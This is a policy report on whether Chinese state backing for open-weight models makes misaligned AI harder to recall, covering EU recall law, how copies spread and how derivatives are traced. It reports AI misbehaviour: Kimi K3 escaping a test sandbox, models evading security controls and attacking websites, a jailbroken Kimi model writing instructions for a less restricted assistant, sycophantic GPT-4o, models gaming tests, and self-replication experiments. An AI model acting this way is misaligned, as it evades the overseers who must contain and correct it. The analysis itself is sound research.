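# Chinese State Support for Open-Weight AI and the Recall of Misaligned Models

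## Open weights, misalignment and the argument about China

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that make it work. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and Chinese leaders and ministries encourage those companies to publish them. Anyone who downloads such a model can copy it and pass it on. A developer who later finds unintended behavior in the model can correct its own copy and take down its download page, but it cannot correct or remove all the other copies. The dispute is over whether official support for open release in China therefore makes misaligned AI harder to correct.

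### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with a piece of text to produce more text. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the output comes close to what the developer wants. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* puts the number of weights in the billions, which is too low for the largest models. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion and activates 95 billion at a time, according to Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. The weights store what the model has learned, including any training to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model or alter it by training it further.

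A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and others use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. With an open-weight model, the public can download, use and modify the weights. The developer of a fully open-source model usually also discloses the training data, the complete source code and the training process, according to *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026). Few developers disclose this much, and the press and the companies themselves often say "open-source" when they mean open-weight. The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters little for recall, because the weights alone are enough to keep a model running.

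Licences matter somewhat more. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese developers were moving towards permissive terms. Alibaba limited some of its 2024 models to research, and DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its December 2024 model. Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1, both from 2025, have standard software licences that allow broad use, modification and redistribution. These licences therefore permit people to keep distributing a faulty version of either model.

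The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a closed model can detect and disrupt misuse, improve its safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access and withdraw the model. Open release permanently ends these options. AISI also lists a dependable base that providers cannot change or discontinue among the benefits of open weights. Businesses can therefore build on published weights without fearing that the developer will switch them off, but this also prevents the developer from doing so when it should.

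### Misalignment and misuse

Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims or act in ways that its developers and users did not intend. In a case from August 2026, Kimi K3, a model by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, broke out of a British government sandbox, a sealed testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), which relies on the American cybersecurity firm Frontier Security. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, reported that the model found loopholes in the sandbox that let it onto the internet. The model attacked no third party, and whoever left the loopholes bears some of the blame, but the escape still counts as misalignment because the sandbox was meant to contain the model.

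Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses a model to cause. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. On that account, the model did what its users wanted, and the users were at fault.

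Misuse and misalignment call for different remedies, because recall is more likely to work against misalignment. A hacker has good reason to keep an old copy of a model if the new version would refuse more requests. A company whose software assistant is misaligned would normally want the repaired version, provided that it hears of the fault and can afford the change. An argument about correcting misaligned models should therefore not rely on evidence about hackers.

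The line between misuse and misalignment can blur in practice. Mindgard, an AI security company, got an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, to drop its restrictions by convincing it that it was operating in a sandbox. This was simulated misuse. But CBS News reports that, according to Mindgard, the model then kept producing dangerous material without further prompting and wrote the instructions for a second assistant with fewer restrictions than its own. The account comes only from Mindgard, which has a commercial interest because it sells protection against such failures. Moonshot had not replied to Mindgard or CBS News.

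These problems are not unique to China or to open weights. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models are closed, both reported that their models had evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. Ding and Anderson treat those incidents as the more serious ones. But Anthropic and OpenAI could restrict or change the models because they ran on the companies' own machines. A developer that publishes its weights has no such control over copies that others have downloaded. Moonshot had planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July, and news of the escape came on 7 August.

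### The Chinese developers

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish powerful models. The best known is DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, led to the largest one-day loss by any company in American stock market history, when shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) makes the GLM models, and MiniMax is another start-up of the same generation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have less computing power than the big technology groups, and each has tended to concentrate on one flagship model and then publish it. DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro in August 2026. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 the same month, after carrying out security reviews and alerting organisations to weaknesses in their systems.

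The large companies are less uniform. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of proprietary models until the company reversed course in June 2025 and published its Ernie 4.5 models. Tencent, Huawei and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also pursue open models, though ByteDance keeps its flagship Doubao models closed.

Alibaba stands somewhere in between. Its Qwen family is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world (the company claims more than 3 billion downloads, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*), but Alibaba has often withheld the weights of its best model. A table by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, lists Qwen3-Max, of September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, of March 2026, as available only through an API. In August 2026 Alibaba released the weights of a Max-tier model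 for the first time, Qwen3.8-Max, as Lv reported. Its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, unveiled three months later, is not open-weight, and The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* mentions only a promise of smaller versions soon. By then the Chinese Ministry of Commerce had proposed export controls that would cover some AI models. These companies decide model by model whether to release weights, and any claim about what the state has caused must allow for that.

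### How far open models trail closed ones

The best open models are months behind the best closed ones. If they were years behind, a misaligned open model that nobody could recall would be little more than a nuisance. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long ago the best closed model matched the best open model's current score. From January to May 2026 the lag averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its GPT-5.5. This estimate is imprecise because the models' margins of error overlap. Kimi K2.6, a leading open model of April 2026, scored 151.6, with a margin of error from about 148 to 159, while GPT-5.5, from the same week, scored 158.2, with a margin from about 155 to 166.

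AISI tested only cyber skills. It gave the models 70 individual tasks, such as finding software flaws and reverse engineering, and simulated networks to break into. It then matched each open model with the closed models that did about as well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from February on the individual tasks, but on the simulated networks it got only as far as a model from the previous November. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from a small number of simulations, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

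Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the most cyber-capable American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the American government's testing centre, reports results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for those American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders, so the results are evidence about small and weakly protected networks at most.

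Later estimates are larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber skills for GLM-5.3 as of October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects from news reports that the general gap could grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies have made it harder to train on their models' outputs. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into seven or eight. It adds that tests may also overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose versions may perform worse than the original.

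By any of these figures, an open model published late in 2026 can do roughly what the best closed models could do earlier the same year, so it is capable enough for a fault in it to matter.

### The argument

The case against Chinese official support can be put in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Official support increases the number, the capability or the reach of open-weight releases.
2. Nobody can fully recall weights after their release; that is, nobody can get every copy returned, disabled or taken out of service.
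3. Developers or outsiders will find some models to be misaligned only after release.
4. Therefore official support reduces the ability to correct misaligned models.

Premise 1 is a causal claim that uses "or" to join three different effects. More releases make it more likely that one of them has a serious fault, greater capability makes the fault more dangerous, and wider reach means more copies to find in a recall. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that the government's support has played a substantial part in the success of Chinese open-weight models, though they do not think it is the only cause and see no guarantee that it will last. It is hard to tell how much of the output would have appeared without that support, since the companies also have commercial reasons to publish.

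Premise 2 has the widest agreement. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large international group of experts wrote for governments, holds that once weights are public there is no way to roll back all copies or ensure that they all receive safety updates. A recall that reaches nine users in ten differs from one that reaches none, but the premise is true in both cases because it includes the word "fully".

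The Kimi K3 episode supports premise 3, but it is a single, mild case. There is also a more general reason to accept the premise. In the second edition of the same report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Their conclusion concerns dangerous capabilities, but it applies at least as well to misalignment, since a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass the test. Open weights make testing harder still, because others may change the model afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that few evaluations examine what a model can do after someone has retrained it for harmful ends.

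The conclusion follows only with an additional assumption about what would have happened without official support. If a given model would have stayed closed, its developer would have kept the power to correct it, and support took that power away. If the company would never have built the model, support added to the stock of models that can't be recalled. But if a developer elsewhere would have published an equally capable model, with as many users and a similar chance of faults, the world would hold about as many uncorrectable copies as it does now. Premises 1 to 3 do not establish which of these is the usual case. Someone can also accept the conclusion and still favor open release, if they think its benefits outweigh the loss of some power to correct models.

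Defenders of open release have two main replies. The first is that outsiders who can examine the weights find faults sooner. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that open models let people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought it at least as likely that open models make safeguards harder to develop. The second reply is that capable weights would spread anyway, because developers outside China publish them too. Meta did so with Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and said it would do the same with its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2.

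## What it takes to recall or patch a model

The word "recall" covers four different acts, and premise 2 is truer of some than of others. A developer that finds a fault in a model can warn its users, withdraw the model (stop distributing new copies), disable the copies already in use (or persuade their holders to do so), or replace those copies with a corrected version (a patch). The developer of a closed model can do all of this alone. A developer that has published the weights can still issue a warning and take down its own download page, but it cannot disable or replace a copy without the help of whoever holds it.

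Developers can patch a model without changing its weights. They can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) or add a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks some of them). These are often the fastest repairs, but they only work on machines where somebody has installed them.

### What European law means by recall

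The European Union's AI Act defines both recall and withdrawal. These definitions matter to Chinese developers because, as the European Commission explains, the Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, a recall is any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers have it. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows that the EU's 2026 amendments did not change either definition.

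Returning a downloaded file achieves very little, because the holder can send it back and still have it. The holder can take a model out of service, but the developer can only ask for this. The developer also cannot disable the model remotely, because ordinary weights have no switch for doing so. However, the definition depends on what a measure aims to do, whether or not it succeeds. On a literal reading, a developer that posted a notice asking everyone to delete a model would have carried out a recall even if nobody complied. The definition also leaves out hobbyists, because the Act does not count people as deployers when they use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

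Withdrawal is easier to apply to weights, because the developer can take down the page where it hosts them. Copies hosted by others are harder to classify. Under the Act, a person makes a system or model available on the market only by supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A company that sells access to the old weights seems to meet this definition, but a volunteer who re-uploads them for free may not.

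A separate provision, *Article 93* (text as of 27 July 2026), gives the European Commission power over the models themselves. The Commission may ask a provider to restrict the supply of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. Its AI Office may first hold talks with the provider. If the provider of one of the most capable models then offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

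Article 93 refers to the recall of a model, but Article 3 defines recall only for a system, such as a chatbot with a model inside it. The Commission would have to extend that definition to models. A greater difficulty is that the request goes to the provider, and the provider of an open-weight model does not control most of the copies. Another company that has built a product on the weights is the provider of that product and would have to receive a separate request under other parts of the Act.

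### Car recalls and security updates

Car makers and software companies both repair products they have already sold, but they reach the owners in different ways. A car maker uses ownership records to write to the owners of faulty cars, who bring them to a workshop where a mechanic replaces the part. Some owners ignore the letter, but the maker can see which cars are still unrepaired and write again. A software company often does not need to know who its customers are, because the program on a phone or laptop checks the company's servers from time to time for a new version and installs it, in many cases without asking.

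Developers who publish weights usually have no record of who holds them and no connection for sending updates. People can download the weights without giving a name and, unlike car owners, can make further copies. The weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until another program loads it, so they cannot check for updates themselves. A developer could build an update check into the program it recommends for running the model, but holders can use a different one.

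### Two corrections of closed models

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's specification for model behaviour has a section against sycophancy. The fault therefore counts as misalignment, and it appeared in ordinary conversations without anyone trying to cause harm.

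OpenAI blames a combination of training changes that had each looked useful. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Together the changes weakened the reward that had limited flattery. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before launch, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

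The company then watched usage and feedback for two days. By Sunday, 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI published its first full explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, once the old version was back. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, none of whom had to do anything to receive the correction.

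The second case was a suspension. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls this "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and objects that the reason was too slight to justify it.

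The reason was a risk of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including much weaker Anthropic models and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and its account does not include the government's reasoning.

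The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which the company says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

In both cases the company could reach every user at once because the model ran on machines that it or its cloud partners controlled. This control also exposes customers to a risk that users of published weights do not face. When Fable 5 was suspended, customers with no part in the dispute lost access to it for almost three weeks, over a finding whose seriousness Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

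### The same steps with published weights

If OpenAI had published the weights of the April 2025 update, the first difficulty would have been noticing the fault. OpenAI found it by watching how people used ChatGPT, and Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. Nobody can monitor an open-weight model centrally in this way, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). A developer that also runs the model as a service would still see the fault there. It would not see faults that appear only after others retrain the model or connect it to their own tools, unless those people reported them.

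The developer could easily post a notice, but would have trouble warning everyone because it would have no list of who has the model. Many people who use a model through another company's product don't know which model it is, and a derivative may have a different name from the original.

Changing the system prompt, which gave OpenAI its first relief within hours, would be of limited help with an open-weight model. A developer can publish a better prompt or a classifier, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Casper and colleagues note that holders can trivially disable such safeguards. When the fault is misalignment, a holder is more likely to never install the safeguard than to remove it on purpose.

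Next, the developer could withdraw the model from its own page, but the permissive licences now common among Chinese developers would let everyone else go on distributing it. The process fails at disabling the copies already in circulation. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could reverse the first release but not the second, and Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. They do not claim that gpt-oss-120b needed a recall, so the comparison is only about what OpenAI could have done.

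The developer could still replace the model by publishing corrected weights, but each holder would have to hear of them, download them, check that their own products still worked, and then switch. Anyone who had trained the old model further on their own data would have to repeat that training on the new one, because correcting the original does not change the models derived from it.

### What happened to WizardLM-2

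In April 2024, a Microsoft team tried to take back published weights. It had released WizardLM-2, a language model, and deleted it from the internet a few hours later. The team, which was part of Microsoft Research Asia according to Android Authority, apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test, which checks for output such as insults and threats. By then several people had downloaded the model. They put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could ever remove it from the internet.

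The withdrawal seems to have made the model more popular. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, reported a surge of interest from people who assumed the model must be toxic. OctoAI kept offering it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so customers could not have told from the name that it was the model Microsoft had deleted.

OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* also reports a toxicity test that another company, Vijil, ran on the model. Over 9,900 prompts, WizardLM-2 scored 98.33, where higher is better, and the model Microsoft had built it from scored 89.46. WizardLM-2 did slightly worse than that model on the 50 prompts that Vijil classed as adversarial attacks. OctoAI had a commercial reason to publish good news about a model it was offering. But if the result is right, the copies still in circulation were less toxic than a model that was already public.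 WizardLM-2 is therefore good evidence that withdrawing a model fails to remove copies, even when the withdrawal comes only a few hours after release. It is weak evidence of how holders respond when a developer reports a real fault, since Microsoft had reported only a missing test.

Graham Webster, a researcher at Stanford University, expects much the same in China. In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, from July 2026, he writes that withdrawing weights after release would have "no practical effect" because copies would still be online. He thinks companies might nevertheless take models off the main platforms to comply formally with an order. His claim that withdrawal would have no practical effect may go a little too far, since some people looking for the old model in the usual place would take a newer one if they found it there. Webster gives no example of a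 Chinese laboratory withdrawing published weights over misalignment, and the accounts of WizardLM-2 mention none either.

### Who would take the fix

The people and companies that hold a faulty model fall into three groups. Some hear of the fix and want it, some hear of it and refuse it, and some never hear of it, perhaps because they use a renamed derivative or because nobody maintains the installation any more. The residual share is the part of the model's use that continues with the fault after a recall. If *a* is the share of use that belongs to holders who hear of the fix and want it, and *i* is the fraction of that share for which they install it, the residual share is 1 − *a* × *i*. If *a* were 70% and *i* were 80%, the recall would correct 56% of the model's use and leave 44% faulty. These numbers are invented, and the true ones would differ from model to model.

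In a case of misuse, the hackers who deliberately keep the old version matter most. A recall could correct 56% or even 90% of the model's total use without preventing any attacks, because the attackers would all still be using the old version.

Misalignment is different because the fault can appear in anyone's copy. If a coding model sometimes deletes its users' files, each company that installs the fix removes some of the danger, and a recall that corrected 56% of the use would prevent about 56% of the damage. The obstacles are mostly practical, such as reaching users and making the change easy for them, and a developer can reduce both.

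No misaligned open model has been recalled, so *a* and *i* can't be measured, and the argument rests on holders' incentives. Some holders who want a fix will still put off installing it. Anthropic's new classifier made Fable 5 refuse harmless coding requests more often, and a company running its own copy of such a model might have decided to wait for something better. A patch that also changed how the model wrote or reasoned could break products that other companies had adjusted to the old behavior.

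### A fault that users like

Flattery is a hard case because holders may not see it as a fault. The users who tried OpenAI's update before launch seemed to like it, and thumbs-up ratings had helped cause the flattery. OpenAI could overrule those users, but if the weights had been public, a company with a companionship app might have compared the two versions, seen that its customers preferred the flattering one, and kept it.

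Some users are strongly attached to the AI systems they talk to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that 33% of 2,028 people surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year, and 4% of all participants did so daily. The report also examined an online forum for users of AI companions, where people posted at more than 30 times the normal hourly rate during one outage. Many posts described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. People who post on such a forum are probably more attached than most, and they were reacting to the loss of a service rather than a correction to it. Still, some of them could plausibly look for a copy of the old model if its developer replaced it with a less warm one.

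This case shows that the difference between misalignment and misuse is only a rough guide to who will accept a fix. A better guide is whether the person who decides on the fix also suffers from the fault. A company whose files disappear does, but the owner of a companionship app may earn more from the fault while its customers bear the harm, which they may not notice for a long time. When the fault benefits the holder, a recall for misalignment meets the same refusal as a recall for misuse. Some holders would still accept a fix for flattery, since user feedback helped persuade OpenAI to reverse the flattering update within days.

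### A model that can copy itself

The other hard case is a model that copies itself to machines without their owners' permission. Those owners would want the copy gone but would not know they had it, so they would be like the holders who never hear of the fix. The model could also keep making copies during the recall. The estimate that correcting 56% of the use prevents about 56% of the damage would then no longer hold, because one remaining copy might be enough to restart the spread.

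The UK AI Security Institute tests models on four stages of this task: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on the new machine and keeping it running. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble installing copies and keeping them running.

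The UK AI Security Institute tested the steps separately in a sandbox, using simulated versions of services such as payment companies where it could. In the real world, a model would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing, so these figures do not mean that the models could copy themselves 60% of the time. The institute had found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves unprompted, though its results only cover models released up to October 2025.

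In May 2026 the American group Palisade Research reported a newer test that combined these steps, in which AI models broke into computers, copied themselves there and used the copies to attack more machines. According to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), the researchers tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Alibaba's Qwen, on computers in which they had planted security flaws. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they worried less about a model acting on its own than about criminals using such models to automate attacks. Those criminals would be misusing the models and would refuse any recall.

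Open release makes one of the four stages, getting the weights, trivial. A closed model has to copy its weights off its developer's guarded machines before it can run anywhere else, while an open-weight model can download its own, as anyone can. It still needs somewhere to run, which limits the largest models most. A model the size of Qwen3.8-Max, with its 2.4 trillion weights, needs a large amount of expensive hardware, and the owner would probably notice that something else was using it. Smaller models could run unnoticed on many more machines, but they are less capable of breaking into them.

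## Where released copies go and who can still act on them

A recall of a faulty Chinese open-weight model would reach further if a few companies ran most of the copies in use than if thousands of people each ran their own. A company that sells access to the model can replace it for all its customers at once, but a copy on a private laptop stays as it is until its owner changes it.

### From the developer's page to a private machine

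Chinese developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, and often on ModelScope, a similar platform that Alibaba set up. Either the developer or the platform can take the weights down. The developer can also put corrected weights at the same address. Some users would then receive them automatically, because their software downloads the model by name each time it starts. Software that keeps its own copy, or is set to use a particular version, would continue using the old weights.

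Mirrors are identical copies on other pages or sites. Hugging Face could find the mirrors on its own servers, because identical files have the same checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. Hugging Face has no power over copies elsewhere. The people who run mirrors know which model they have, but they may not follow the developer's announcements.

Many users want a smaller file that fits on a cheaper machine. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. Volunteers and companies upload quantised versions, often in formats meant for personal computers. Lambert and Brand (2026) note in *The ATOM Report*, a survey of how widely people use open language models, that such re-uploads are especially common for small, popular models. A quantised file has a different checksum from the original, so a platform has to rely on the file's label to connect the two. Uploaders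 could quantise the corrected weights too, but some will have lost interest by the time those are released.

Other people train a model further, for example on legal documents, or merge the weights of several models into one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts these models as derived, along with quantised ones, because they all inherit another model's weights. The maker of a derivative normally knows its parent and can redo the work, but people who download the derivative may not know the parent. Hugging Face has a field for naming it, but relies on makers to fill it in accurately. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the description pages of the platform's 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. Almost all the models had one, but developers rarely disclosed in any standard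 way which other models had influenced theirs.

A commercial host knows which weights it has loaded and can swap them for every customer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them as the main remaining means of control after release. Concordia AI, an AI safety group, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, a Chinese open-weight developer. A host may still keep a withdrawn model, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2.

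Some companies run models on their own servers, often to keep their data in-house. Their engineers can replace a faulty model if they know it is there, but they may not know if it came inside a tool whose supplier never named it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) notes that when an audit finds a fault in one model, the organisation has to work out which of its other models descend from the faulty one before it can retire, retrain or protect them.

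Only the owner of a private machine can act on a copy stored there. The owner knows they installed a model, but may know it only by a derivative's name and has no particular reason to read the developer's notices. The maker of the program that runs the model could display a warning if it knew which models to warn about.

### What the download figures count

Published figures for the spread of Chinese models are all large, but they measure different things. Luong (2026) put the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face at over 100,000 in March 2026. The figure comes from the key findings of *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The key findings don't explain how the derivatives were counted, so the total could include many models that nobody uses and miss derivatives whose makers never named the model they built on.

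Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models and count a derivative only if its maker names one of these as the parent and it has more than five downloads. They leave out re-uploads in formats for personal computers. By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama models fell to 11%. A fault in a popular Qwen model could therefore pass to a large share of the models other developers build.

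Lambert and Brand also count 1.15 billion downloads of the Chinese models on their list by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Qwen accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights made up about three quarters of all downloads. Qwen leads among these small models with 44% of downloads, and DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion weights with 47%.

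In July 2026 Wang Weiming, an official at China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, said that global downloads of the country's open-source models had passed 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). The article doesn't explain how the downloads were counted. The figure is almost nine times Lambert and Brand's total from four months earlier. Growth cannot explain most of the difference, since Qwen was adding only about 154 million downloads a month in February. The ministry may have included ModelScope and other platforms, or image and speech models, which Lambert and Brand leave out.

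Even an accurate download count would not show how many copies are in use. Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files as a download, so one company's automated tests can add a hundred downloads of a small model every day. A cloud company that downloads a large model once and serves it to a million people may add only one. Download counts therefore tend to overstate the use of small models and understate the use of large ones.

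Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights, was heavily used despite few downloads. Xiaomi released it in December 2025, and by January it was handling 27.2% of the text that open models processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Its downloads did not rise comparably. OpenRouter's figures cover only its own customers and the ten most-used open models each month, so they also leave out use on private machines and company servers.

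### How a fault passes to a derivative

A derivative starts with its parent's weights and therefore its parent's faults. Further training usually changes a model only slightly, because it is meant to adapt the model to a task and uses far less computing power than the original training. Nikolić and colleagues observe that a derivative's output usually stays closer to its parent's than to that of unrelated models.

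Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, measured how many of a parent model's mistakes a derivative repeats. They selected 40 multiple-choice exam questions on which the parent preferred a wrong answer by a wide margin, regardless of the order of the options, and an unrelated model seldom made the same mistake. They then gave these questions to other models. In one example, where the parent was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 39 of the 40 wrong answers were repeated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba made by training the parent further. Qwen3-1.7B, an Alibaba model from a later generation that does not descend from Qwen2.5-7B, repeated 10.

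These results show that ordinary further training can leave a parent model's errors almost untouched when nobody is trying to remove them. They do not show that derivatives inherit 39 out of 40 faults in general, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked the mistakes most likely to survive further training, and a wrong exam answer is simpler than a tendency to flatter users or break out of a sandbox.

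Further training can also create faults that the original model did not have. Tse and colleagues cite research in which common, harmless training data weakened a model's safeguards without anyone intending it. Correcting the original model would not repair such a fault.

Derivatives can have their own derivatives. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) traces families on Hugging Face through three rounds of further training. To correct the last model in such a chain, its maker would have to wait for new versions of the two models between it and the original, or start again from the corrected original. If the maker of either intermediate model has abandoned it, the repair stops there unless somebody else takes over.

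### Finding a faulty model's descendants

When makers do not name a model's parent, researchers can try to infer it from the model's behavior. Nikolić and colleagues send the same short, random prompts to a suspected derivative and its possible parent, and record the next token (a word or piece of a word) that each produces. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which most models would complete in the same way. They measure similarity as the fraction of prompts on which the two models produce the same token.

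Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so no fixed level of similarity proves that one model descends from another. Nikolić and colleagues therefore call a model a derivative only if it agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with each of several unrelated models. They tested this method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with up to 4 billion weights. When it identified a model as a derivative, it was right 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the true derivatives.

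Zhang and colleagues tested two methods on 56 other models: the one by Nikolić and colleagues, and their own, which looks for inherited wrong answers. They set each method to wrongly link only 1% of unrelated pairs of models. At that setting, their method found 87.8% of the related pairs, and the other found 19.4%.

Much of this gap comes from the format of the prompts. A chat model normally receives each request inside a template that marks who is speaking, while a base model, which hasn't been trained for conversation, receives plain text. Comparing tokens works badly when the parent gets plain text and the suspect gets a template. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model plain text, the older method ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 98.8% of the time, compared with 96.5% for their own method. The older method works well if the tester controls the format, but testers often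 can't do that with a model on somebody else's service.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how the models ran, for example by giving them different system prompts or letting them retrieve documents. Their method still found 93.5% of related pairs at the same rate of false alarms. A developer could therefore use it to check whether a host was offering a faulty model under another name. The developer could not check copies on laptops or a company's internal servers, because it cannot send prompts to them.

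Searching a whole platform is harder. Casper and colleagues write that mapping the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons and is not feasible with current methods. A recall needs fewer comparisons, since the developer only has to compare each candidate with one known parent. Zhang and colleagues' check takes 38 seconds per model, so checking 100,000 models would take one machine about 44 days, plus the time to download and load them. False alarms would be a greater burden, because a 1% error rate across a million unrelated models would produce 10,000 wrong matches that somebody would have to sort out.

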